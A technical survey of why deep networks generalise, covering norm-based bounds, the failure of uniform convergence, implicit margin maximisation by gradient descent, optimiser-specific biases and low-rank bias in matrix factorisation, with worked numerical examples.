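The first half of the proof shows that a small norm implies a short program. Every non-zero weight has size at least δ, so a network has at most ‖θ‖²/δ² of them. Listing their positions and values turns the network into a program, and the positions take up most of the space, at about log₂(‖θ‖²/δ²) bits each. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in a large matrix by choosing which entries are non-zero. About n/log₂ n entries of size δ are enough to store n bits, and the rest of the network reads and runs the program.

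This also gives a bound on test error. If a network fits all m training examples and always halts, its test error is at most about (‖θ‖²/δ²) · log₂‖θ‖² / m, plus smaller terms. The bound doesn't involve a margin or a product of norms, and it applies to networks of any size. Musat also proves that the best possible solution under weight decay of a suitable strength compresses the data almost as well as the best program.

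This is the most literal form of the claim that small weights mean simple functions, but its setting is very different from that of an ordinary trained network. The link between size and simplicity comes from the fixed step δ, which makes the squared norm a stand-in for the number of non-zero weights. If δ is 0.001, a weight of 0.1 counts as 10,000 non-zero weights instead of one. The approximation also becomes accurate very slowly. For a program of a million bits, C/log₂ C is about 50,000, but the matrix used in the proof would need about 376,000 non-zero entries. Musat adds that the theorem concerns only the networks with the smallest norm, not the ones that training finds, and that it needs an architecture that can run any program.

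### Measuring from the starting point

Much of a trained network's norm comes from its random initial weights and is little guide to what the network has learned. Subtracting those weights makes it possible to measure how far training has moved the network. The reference matrices of Bartlett and colleagues allow this, but their measure sums distances over the neurons. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such a sum can be arbitrarily larger than the Frobenius norm.

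Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, get a much smaller bound for two-layer networks. With one output, their main quantity is

Σ |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖,

where v_j is the outgoing weight of hidden neuron j, and w_j and w_j⁰ are its incoming weights after and before training. This is a version of the path norm that starts from the initial weights. It is never larger than the corresponding product of Frobenius norms and can be much smaller. Suppose 10,000 hidden neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.01, and training moves the incoming weights of just one neuron, by a distance of 1. The product of Frobenius norms is 1, but the path norm is 0.01, because it pairs each movement with the outgoing weight that carries it.

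Lei and Xie tested the bound on two easy tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden neurons and more than 200 million weights, and was trained on 13,007 images. Their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, with all constants included, and none of the earlier bounds they computed did. So a norm-based bound can be informative for a network with far more weights than examples. However, they stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after at most 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Short training keeps the weights close to where they started, and the networks didn't have to fit every example. The experiments also varied the width but not the number of examples, and the most serious problem with norm-based bounds concerns the number of examples.

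### Norms that grow with the training set

A bound on test error should fall as the training set grows, just as test error itself does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds rose instead. They trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST training sets of various sizes. They used SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Using the same margin criterion each time made the norms comparable across training sets.

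| Quantity | Change with the number of examples m |
|---|---|
| Test error | Falls as m^(−0.43) |
| Distance from the initial weights | Grows at least as fast as m^0.4 |
| Product of spectral norms | Grows roughly in proportion to m |
| The bounds, including the division by √m | Grow at least as fast as m^0.68 |

With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third of its previous value, while two norm-based bounds become more than six times as large. One is by Bartlett and colleagues, and the other is a similar bound that Neyshabur and others proved by a different method. Both divide the norm terms by √m, where m is the number of training examples, so they fall only if the norm terms grow more slowly than √m, and here the norm terms grow faster. An older bound that counts weights does shrink with more data, although it is vacuous.

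This also limits where the correlation between norms and test error holds. Networks with larger norms tended to do worse than others that fit the same data, but across training sets of different sizes, the networks with the largest norms did best.

Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to fix the bounds. Choosing a larger margin didn't stop the growth. Measuring distance from some better central point than the initial weights didn't help either, because two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew. The distance from the initial weights grew under squared loss too, so the cause isn't only that cross-entropy rewards ever larger outputs. The bounds did behave better with larger batches, and updating on one example at a time, as they did, is unusual in practice, so the exact exponents are specific to this set-up.

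### Why uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the method of proof rather than the choice of norm. Uniform convergence requires training and test error to be close for every function in a set, on all but a small share of possible training sets. A smaller set of functions gives a better bound, so they keep only the functions that the algorithm outputs on typical training sets. They construct a case in which even this smallest possible set gives a useless bound.

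The example is a linear classifier trained on m inputs, each with two parts. The first part is a short signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second is random Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with a squared length of about 32, where D is much larger than m. The weights start at zero, and a single gradient step adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This makes the weights on the signal part 2mu, and the weights on the noise part the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its input's label.

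If we multiply each output by the correct label, a positive result means a correct prediction. The signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4 to this result on every input. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If D is 10,000 times m, the noise's contribution is typically about 0.3 in size, so the classifier is almost always right. For a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's noise, which contributes about 32, for a total of about 36.

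Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels, makes the noise contribute −32 and brings the total to −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same datasets for every classifier. Whichever are excluded, some dataset remains along with its reversed version. The classifier trained on that dataset has a test error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversed version. The difference is close to 1, so the bound must be close to 1 too.

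The linear bound from the start of this section also fails in this example. The weight vector has length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is about 36. The complexity divided by the margin is therefore at most 6√m × 5.7 / (36√m), or about 0.94, however much data there is. The norm grows because the classifier stores the noise of each training example, but that noise is harmless on new inputs.

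Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although they were just as typical of the task as the originals. They conjecture that SGD finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. A norm would reflect these distortions even though they hardly affect test error.

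The proof doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with weight decay, and it applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions.

### The replies

The two-sided bound fails because the classifier's error on the reversed dataset is far higher than its test error. That gap is harmless, since a bound only needs to rule out a test error far above the training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, avoid the problem by considering only low-norm functions that fit the training data perfectly. This excludes the reversed dataset, because the classifier doesn't fit it. They studied linear regression with noisy labels and more weights than examples. Ordinary uniform convergence over all low-norm functions can't show that anything has been learned there,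 but they argue that the restricted version can explain why the smallest-norm solution predicts well. Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a general result of this type for Gaussian data. The norm is again central to the explanation, but for linear regression rather than neural networks.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy's *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) compares the trained classifier with a simpler surrogate. In the Gaussian example, averaging out the noise gives a surrogate that keeps only the weights on the signal. This surrogate scores 4 on every input and belongs to a very small set of functions, so uniform convergence gives a good bound for it. The original classifier differs from the surrogate on new inputs only by noise with a typical size of 0.3, which is rarely enough to change a prediction, so the original has a good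 bound too. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that the surrogate has a good bound, but argued that uniform convergence can't extend it to the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues extend it with a separate argument about the difference between the two classifiers. The method requires knowing which part of the classifier is noise, which is easy in a constructed example, but nobody knows how to separate out the noise in a typical deep network.

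Both replies show that the impossibility proof applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, but neither explains the MNIST measurements, in which networks trained on more data had a larger product of norms and made fewer mistakes.

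## The view that gradient descent controls the norm by itself

Norm-based bounds can explain why networks do well on new data only if training produces networks with small norms, or at least with margins that are large relative to their norms. Weight decay might encourage this, but networks often do well without weight decay. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, suggested that the training algorithm keeps the norm down even without an added penalty.

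### Larger networks with lower test error

Their evidence came from networks with one hidden layer, trained by SGD without explicit regularisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit every training example. The test error kept falling as they added neurons beyond that point, and it didn't go back up even when the network had more weights than training examples. If the number of weights determined capacity, the extra neurons should have raised the test error.

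Larger networks might do better because they can represent the true pattern more accurately. To rule this out, the researchers trained a very small network, with 4 hidden neurons for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed all the labels, including those in the test set, to match its predictions. A network of that size could then represent the pattern exactly. Test error still fell as they added neurons, even when they made 5% of the labels random. Replacing SGD with a method that uses all the data at every step gave almost the same results, so the randomness of SGD was not the cause.

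"In Search of the Real Inductive Bias" (Neyshabur et al., 2014) proposes that training leads to solutions of low complexity, "perhaps norm". This would explain why larger networks do better. A larger network can compute everything a smaller one can by setting the extra weights to zero, so the smallest norm that fits the data cannot rise as the network grows. But the paper reports errors rather than norms, and leaves the measure of complexity unidentified. Its argument for norms rests on an analogy with matrix factorisation, where limiting the norm often works better than limiting the number of hidden neurons.

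### The proof for linear regression

In linear regression, gradient descent does find the smallest solution, and the proof is short. Take a linear model w · x with more weights than training examples, and the loss

L(w) = ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)².

The gradient of the linear regression loss ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)² is Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i, so every step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of those inputs.

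Suppose that gradient descent converges to a solution w that fits every example, and let w′ be any other solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so their difference v = w′ − w satisfies v · x_i = 0 for all i. Since w is a combination of the x_i, v is also perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras,

‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²,

so w has the smallest norm of all the solutions.

For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 2) and its target is 5. The solutions are the points where w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error each time, and converges to (1, 2). The norm of this solution is 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

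The result depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), gradient descent ends at (3, 1), because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the input and training never changes the perpendicular part of the weights. In general, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* describes a similar "frozen subspace" in two-layer networks whose first layer is fixed, and argues that small initial weights and early stopping together limit the norm and therefore the Rademacher complexity.

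Gradient descent is also directly linked to explicit regularisation. *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks* (Poggio, Liao and Banburski, 2020) describes gradient descent on a linear model as having a regularising effect that vanishes as training continues. In the example, minimising (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + λ‖w‖² gives the solution (1, 2) × 5/(5 + λ). This lies on the line from the origin to (1, 2), which gradient descent also follows. Stopping after one step, at (0.5, 1), gives the same weights as a penalty of λ = 5, and training to convergence gives the same weights as letting λ shrink to zero.

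### Classification and the maximum margin

If a linear classifier can classify all the training data correctly, the data are called separable. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights of such a solution grow, so gradient descent cannot settle on a solution with the smallest norm. But only the direction of the weights affects the classifier's predictions, and Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which maximises the smallest margin on the training set divided by the weight norm.

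The simplest case shows how fast the norm grows. Take a single training example of length 1, and use the exponential loss e^(−g), where g is the margin. This loss behaves like the logistic loss when g is large. With very small steps, g changes at the rate

dg/dt = e^(−g),

so if g starts at zero, g = ln(t + 1) and the loss is 1/(t + 1). Training for a million units of time instead of a thousand lowers the loss by a factor of a thousand but only doubles the norm, from 6.9 to 13.8.

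Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin). Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit of weight norm and another has a margin of 2. When the norm is 10, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second (e^(−10)/e^(−20)). Later updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins. The weights end up pointing in a direction that is a combination of only these examples, with positive coefficients. This condition identifies the maximum-margin direction.

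The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers every linearly separable dataset, every starting point and any sufficiently small step size. It states that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + (a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The distance between the direction of w and that of ŵ shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, much more slowly than the loss, which shrinks as 1/t. The logarithmic growth also appears, roughly, in their convolutional network. The norm of its last layer was 2.03 times as large at epoch 4,000 as at epoch 50, and ln 4,000 is 2.12 times ln 50.

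### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the argument to deep networks under several assumptions. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^K for some fixed K. ReLU networks with K layers have this property if they have no biases or residual connections. The loss must have an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and at some point in training it must fall low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The theorem allows ordinary gradient descent steps only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. For those, the steps must be infinitely small, an idealisation known as gradient flow.

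Under these assumptions, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the loss is low enough. For the exponential loss, it is

γ̃ = ln(1/L) / ‖W‖^K,

where L is the loss summed over the training examples. The smallest margin dominates that sum, so ln(1/L) is close to the smallest margin. With two examples whose margins are 10 and 20, for instance, ln(1/L) is 9.99995. The same result holds when the product of the layers' norms replaces ‖W‖^K.

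The proof splits the motion of the weights into growth and rotation. Let r be the distance that the normalised weights W/‖W‖ move for each unit increase in ln ‖W‖. Lyu and Li show that

d(ln γ̃)/d(ln ‖W‖) ≥ K r².

The right-hand side is never negative, so the margin can't fall, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. ‖W‖ grows without limit, as (ln t)^(1/K). In a five-layer network, the norm grows by only about 15% between a thousand and a million units of training time.

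The theorem doesn't say that the network reaches the largest possible margin. It guarantees only that any limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖W‖² subject to every training margin being at least 1.

At a stationary point (technically a KKT point), the weights satisfy the first-order conditions that any largest-margin solution must satisfy. These conditions are enough to identify the largest-margin solution for a linear classifier, but a deep network can satisfy them and still have a smaller margin than another solution. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent does not reach the largest margin.

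They also left open the possibility that the direction never settles. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does settle for two-class problems, under similar assumptions and a mild technical condition that ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers all meet. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the normalised margins also settled for DenseNet and ResNet, two standard image networks that the theorem doesn't cover because they have biases and residual connections.

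Ji and Telgarsky prove that training reaches the largest margin, but only for special cases. One is a deep network without ReLU, which computes a linear function. Another is a two-layer network that uses the square of ReLU, where the margin comes close to the best possible if the neurons point in enough different directions late in training. A finite network may not meet that condition.

### How a growing norm can be under control

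Researchers describe this process as norm control even though the norms in these theorems go to infinity. The norm that stays under control is the one a network needs for a given margin, because maximising the margin for a fixed norm is equivalent to minimising the norm for a fixed margin. Suppose a network has a normalised margin of 0.0005 and a product of norms of 4,000 early in training, so its margin is 2. Later it has a normalised margin of 0.001 and a product of 10,000, so its margin is 10. If we scaled both networks to a margin of 1, the earlier one would need a product of 2,000 and the later one only 1,000.

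Poggio, Banburski, Liao and their colleagues make this idea the basis of their explanation for why deep networks generalise. Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, separate each layer into a norm ρ_k and a normalised matrix W̃_k, as in the factorisation behind the product-of-norms experiments. If G_k is the direction in which gradient descent moves layer k, then

dρ_k/dt = W̃_k · G_k, and

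dW̃_k/dt = (1/ρ_k) × (G_k − (W̃_k · G_k) W̃_k).

The second equation removes the part of the gradient that would lengthen W̃_k, so W̃_k can only rotate. An algorithm that explicitly constrained every layer to norm 1 would remove the same part. The normalised weights therefore have the same stationary points under ordinary gradient descent as under that constraint. Poggio and colleagues call this "complexity control".

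The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because a normalised matrix has norm 1 by definition. The subtraction would appear under any training rule, even one that made the network worse. The increase in the margin is what limits complexity, and Lyu and Li's theorem is a more careful argument for this.

The equations do explain why the weight norm and the product of norms tend to go together. In a ReLU network, the product of W_k and the gradient of the output with respect to W_k is the output itself, whichever layer one picks. For the exponential loss, the squared norm of every layer therefore grows at the same rate:

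d(ρ_k²)/dt = 2 Σ e^(−y_i f(x_i)) y_i f(x_i).

Under gradient flow, the differences between the layers' squared norms stay at their initial values. If the initial weights are small, the layers therefore end up with nearly equal norms, and the weight norm determines the product of the layers' norms. A given product requires the smallest weight norm when the layers' norms are equal, so the network ends up close to that minimum.

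### Explaining the product-of-norms experiments

Liao and colleagues cite this theory as the motivation for their experiments. They argue that a larger product means a smaller normalised margin, and the theory adds a reason why training normally keeps that margin from being too small.

But the largest product of norms among their eight networks was nearly three times the smallest, even though the training losses were matched. If gradient descent always found the largest possible margin, the products would all have been about the same, and there would be no correlation to explain. Either training stopped long before the margins converged, or it led to different stationary points with different margins. Poggio and colleagues accept that the second can happen, writing that there are many margin maximisers, that the path of training determines which one a network reaches, and that each will generally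 perform differently on the test set. They say that finding the conditions that lead to the best one is an open problem.

This makes the theory compatible with the experiments, but a weaker explanation of good performance. The theorems also apply to a network that fits random labels. Training increases that network's normalised margin too, yet the network still classifies new images no better than chance. A bias towards large margins can help only if the true labels allow a large enough margin.

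### Square loss and finite norms

Networks trained to output +1 or −1 with the square loss, (f(x) − y)², can classify as well as networks trained with cross-entropy. The maximum-margin theorems don't cover them, because this loss reaches its minimum at a finite norm. In 2020, Poggio and colleagues conjectured that deep networks trained this way do not converge to minimum-norm solutions. A year later, *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* argued that they can, given weight decay and normalisation layers or, in some cases, small initial weights alone.

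If the network fits every label exactly, then ρ y_i f(W̃; x_i) = 1 for every example, where ρ is the product of norms and f(W̃; x) is the normalised output. Every normalised margin y_i f(W̃; x_i) therefore equals 1/ρ. In *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer networks to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The largest normalised output was about 0.002, so fitting the labels required ρ to be around 500.

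If ρ starts close to zero, it has to grow before the network can fit the data, and training tends to find solutions with a small ρ and a large margin first. If ρ starts large, there are many solutions nearby. For example, a last layer with at least as many inputs as there are training examples can usually fit any labels with little change to the earlier layers. Gradient descent can then stop at a solution with a large ρ and small margins. Weight decay pushes ρ down and makes the result depend less on the starting point, although Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee the smallest ρ.

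Xu and colleagues' test results support the account only for large differences in margin. When the share of random labels rose from 20% to 80%, ρ and the test error both rose. Networks that differed only in the scale of their initial weights had more similar margins, and for these networks margin and test accuracy no longer seemed to be related, though Xu and colleagues say the significance of this is unclear.

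*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that under the square loss, no norm or other fixed function of the weights fully describes which solution gradient flow reaches, even for a single ReLU neuron. In some cases a function can describe it up to a constant factor. *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* considers this consistent with its own account, that the bias towards certain solutions comes from starting near zero rather than from minimising a particular function.

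### Is convergence too slow to matter?

Real training never gets near the limit that the maximum-margin theorems describe. The distance to that limit shrinks as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 10,000 steps to 100 million. Even *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, which comes from the same group as the theory of complexity control, says the effect can require very long times and "unreasonably high precision" before it matters in practice.

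Lyu and Li measured how slowly the normalised margin grows. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate, and the margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, nearly seven times as large. By then the training loss was below 10^(−800), too small for standard 64-bit numbers to represent. Networks trained in the usual way therefore stop with margins far below what longer training could reach.

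Soudry and colleagues turn the objection round. They argue that slow convergence explains why it helps to keep training after the training error reaches zero. Their CIFAR-10 results give this only weak support:

| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of last layer | 13.6 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
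| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

The network's error on held-out images fell mostly while it was still correcting mistakes on the training set. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when it made no mistakes on the training set, the held-out error fell by just 0.02 percentage points.

A better reply is that Lyu and Li's theorem also applies at finite times. Once the loss is low enough, the smoothed margin never falls, so training favours larger margins long before it converges. However, the theorem doesn't determine how large the margin will be when training stops. Other algorithms may also converge faster. Poggio and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified linear model, weight normalisation approaches the limit much faster than ordinary gradient descent, and simulations confirmed this.

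### Does the initial scale change the result?

For a linear classifier, the starting point makes no difference in the limit, but it can matter for any realistic amount of training. Suppose ŵ has length 1 and the initial weights have a component of length 10 perpendicular to all the training inputs. Gradient descent never changes this component. After a million steps of size 1, the component along ŵ is about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, so the weights are still about 36 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. If the perpendicular component had length 0.1, the angle would be less than half a degree.

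In deep networks, the initial scale can also affect which stationary point training approaches, so networks that start at different scales may still differ however long they train. Consistent with this, when Liao and colleagues varied only the initial weights, larger ones led to larger products of norms and worse test performance. Defenders of implicit norm control can reply that people normally start with small weights, where the theory predicts the strongest preference for small norms. They can also point out that weight decay reduces the dependence on the starting point, but then the control is no longer purely implicit.

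### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

The preference for a small weight norm is specific to gradient descent and similar methods such as SGD with momentum. Adam, the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the weights trained with gradient descent approached the usual maximum-margin direction, but those trained with Adam still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs.

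In the regression example, the solution depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent moves from (0, 0) towards (1, 2) because the second weight has twice the gradient of the first. An algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient changes both weights equally, and with small steps it ends near (1.67, 1.67). This solution has a larger weight norm, 2.36 instead of 2.24, but it has the smallest ℓ∞ norm of any solution. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest weight, which is 1.67 here instead of 2. Adam behaves much like this algorithm when its gradients change slowly.

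Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam is similarly biased in deep networks, but towards a large margin relative to the largest weight rather than the usual weight norm. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, is biased towards a large margin relative to a norm based on the layers' spectral norms. The proofs require a decaying learning rate and a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. For Adam, they also omit the small constant normally used to avoid dividing by zero.

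The norm that Adam favours can depend on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies linear classifiers and constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example at a time, converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. When Adam uses the full dataset at every step, it favours the ℓ∞ margin. On other datasets, one-example Adam favours a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of an average of recent gradients, converges to the ℓ∞ solution at any batch size.

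Liao and colleagues trained their networks with SGD, for which the weight norm is the natural measure. If the same correlation appeared in networks trained with Adam, these theorems would not explain it in the same way, because Adam can increase the margin it is biased towards while leaving the product of Frobenius norms larger than necessary.

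## The view that implicit regularisation is not about norms

Some researchers accept that gradient descent finds simple solutions but deny that it does so by keeping a norm small. Their strongest evidence comes from the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries, which is simple enough to allow proofs. Others argue that most weight settings that fit the data are already simple, so gradient descent is not the main source of simplicity.

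### Filling in a matrix

Suppose the rows of a matrix are people, the columns are films, and the entries are ratings, most of them missing. The known entries are the training examples and the missing ones are the test examples. Any values for the missing entries fit the training data, so predicting them requires assuming some structure. The usual assumption is that the matrix has low rank. A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row, and rank r if r is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others.

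Gradient descent on the entries themselves doesn't help, because it never changes the missing ones. Matrix factorisation writes the matrix as a product, W = W_2 W_1, and trains the two factors until the product matches the known entries. The two factors form a two-layer network without ReLU. They are large enough for the product to have any rank, so the architecture doesn't force the rank to be low.

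A matrix stretches vectors by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, their sum is the nuclear norm, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. A standard way to recover a low-rank matrix from some of its entries is to choose the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that matches them. This works if enough entries are known.

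In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) trained factorisations to recover symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Such a matrix has 1,275 free entries, but gradient descent with small steps and near-zero initial weights recovered it well. With only 25 measurements, too few for recovery, the solutions still had a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the initial weights and step size shrink towards zero. They proved this for infinitely small steps when the measurement matrices, which hold the coefficients of each sum, commute, meaning that multiplying any two of them in either order gives the same result.

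The conjecture is a version of the norm-control view. Two layers are balanced if W_2ᵀW_2 = W_1W_1ᵀ, which is nearly true when the initial weights are small. Gradient flow keeps balanced layers balanced, and the nuclear norm of their product then equals the product of their Frobenius norms. If the conjecture were true, gradient descent would minimise the product of norms that Liao and colleagues measured in image networks.

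### Evidence for low rank instead

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compared factorisations with the smallest-nuclear-norm solution on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Both methods recovered the true matrix when many entries were known. When fewer were known, the factorisations predicted the missing entries better than the smallest-norm solution, even though their nuclear norm was higher. Their effective rank, a continuous version of rank that gives little weight to small singular values, was lower.

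Arora and colleagues explain this by how the singular values grow. In a factorisation with N balanced layers, each singular value σ of the product changes at the rate

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) × g,

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if that singular value grew. Take two singular values, 1 and 0.1, with the same g. Without factorisation (N = 1) they grow equally fast. With two layers the larger one grows 10 times as fast, and with three layers about 22 times as fast. A few singular values therefore become large while the rest stay close to zero.

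Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the process as a greedy search. In the simplest case, every entry is known and the product starts as α times the identity matrix. A singular value whose target is μ then stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μ), when it rises quickly to μ. If α is one in a million and the targets are 2 and 1, the first rises at about time 3.5 and the second at about 6.9. In between, the matrix is almost exactly rank one. When some entries are missing, training can fit the known ones and stop before the rank rises further. Under some assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow from tiny initial weights behaves like an algorithm that raises the rank by one only when it can't fit the data at the current rank.

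### An example in which every norm goes to infinity

Low rank and a small norm often go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them gradient descent favours. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case in which they conflict. The matrix has first row (x, 1) and second row (1, 0), and only x is missing. Its singular values follow from x:

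| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, and every norm goes to infinity as x does. The effective rank is highest at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows.

Gradient flow can send x to infinity because of the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every exact solution has determinant x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. Training can't change the determinant's sign, so a run that starts with a positive determinant can't reach an exact solution. For the sign to change, a singular value would first have to reach zero. By the growth formula, a singular value's rate of change falls at least in proportion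 to its size as it shrinks, so it never reaches zero.

If the determinant is positive at the start, it therefore stays positive, even though every exact solution has a determinant of −1. Suppose training has brought the two known 1s to their correct values and the known 0 to 0.01. A positive determinant requires 0.01x − 1 > 0, so x must be above 100. When the known 0 has reached 0.001, x must be above 1,000. Razin and Cohen prove that for every norm,

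‖W‖ ≥ a/√L − b,

where L is the training loss and a and b depend only on the norm. Once the norm is large, making the loss 100 times smaller raises this lower bound about tenfold. The result holds for any number of layers from two upwards.

Weights also grow without limit under cross-entropy, but in that case no finite weights bring the loss to zero. Here, x = 0 fits the data exactly with small weights, yet gradient flow moves away from that solution.

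The proof assumes infinitely small steps, balanced layers and a positive initial determinant. If the determinant starts out negative, x can stay finite. When the initial entries are independent and symmetric about zero, the determinant is positive with probability 0.5, and starting with smaller weights doesn't change its sign. The proof also assumes that training reaches zero loss. Razin and Cohen prove this for two layers whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and in their experiments the loss also approached zero with more layers and random initial weights.

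The example also works if the known entry is not exactly zero. If it is 0.01, x must end at 100 or above, whereas the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.01. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) restates the general result that, for any norm, one can choose this entry so that the final norm is finite but exceeds the minimum by as much as one likes.

Strictly speaking, this example doesn't refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, because the conjecture assumes that training converges to a finite solution. Li and colleagues did find a counterexample, in which gradient flow reaches a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002 even though another solution has a nuclear norm of 400.

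Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent minimises rank, and that rank may explain why neural networks generalise. They found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorisation, which extends matrix factorisation to arrays with more than two dimensions and corresponds to a type of non-linear network. However, their 2 × 2 example has no true value of x, so it can't show whether a bias towards low rank or low norm predicts better. It rules out a general law that gradient descent minimises a norm, but small norms could still be typical of trained image classifiers.

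### A single ReLU neuron

With ReLU, gradient flow can miss the smallest-norm solution even when the network is a single neuron. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* gives an example in which the neuron computes max(0, w · x) and has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three whenever s is zero or negative, because ReLU turns the negative value on the third input into zero. The solution with the smallest norm has s = 0. Gradient flow from zero reaches it only if γ = 0, and ends at s ≈ −0.04 if γ = 1, −0.11 if γ = 2 and −0.21 if γ = 5.

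Early in training the neuron's output on the third input is positive, so training pushes s down. Once that output reaches zero, the third input has no further effect and s stops changing. The final s therefore depends on γ, although the same weights (5, −1, s) fit the data for every γ.

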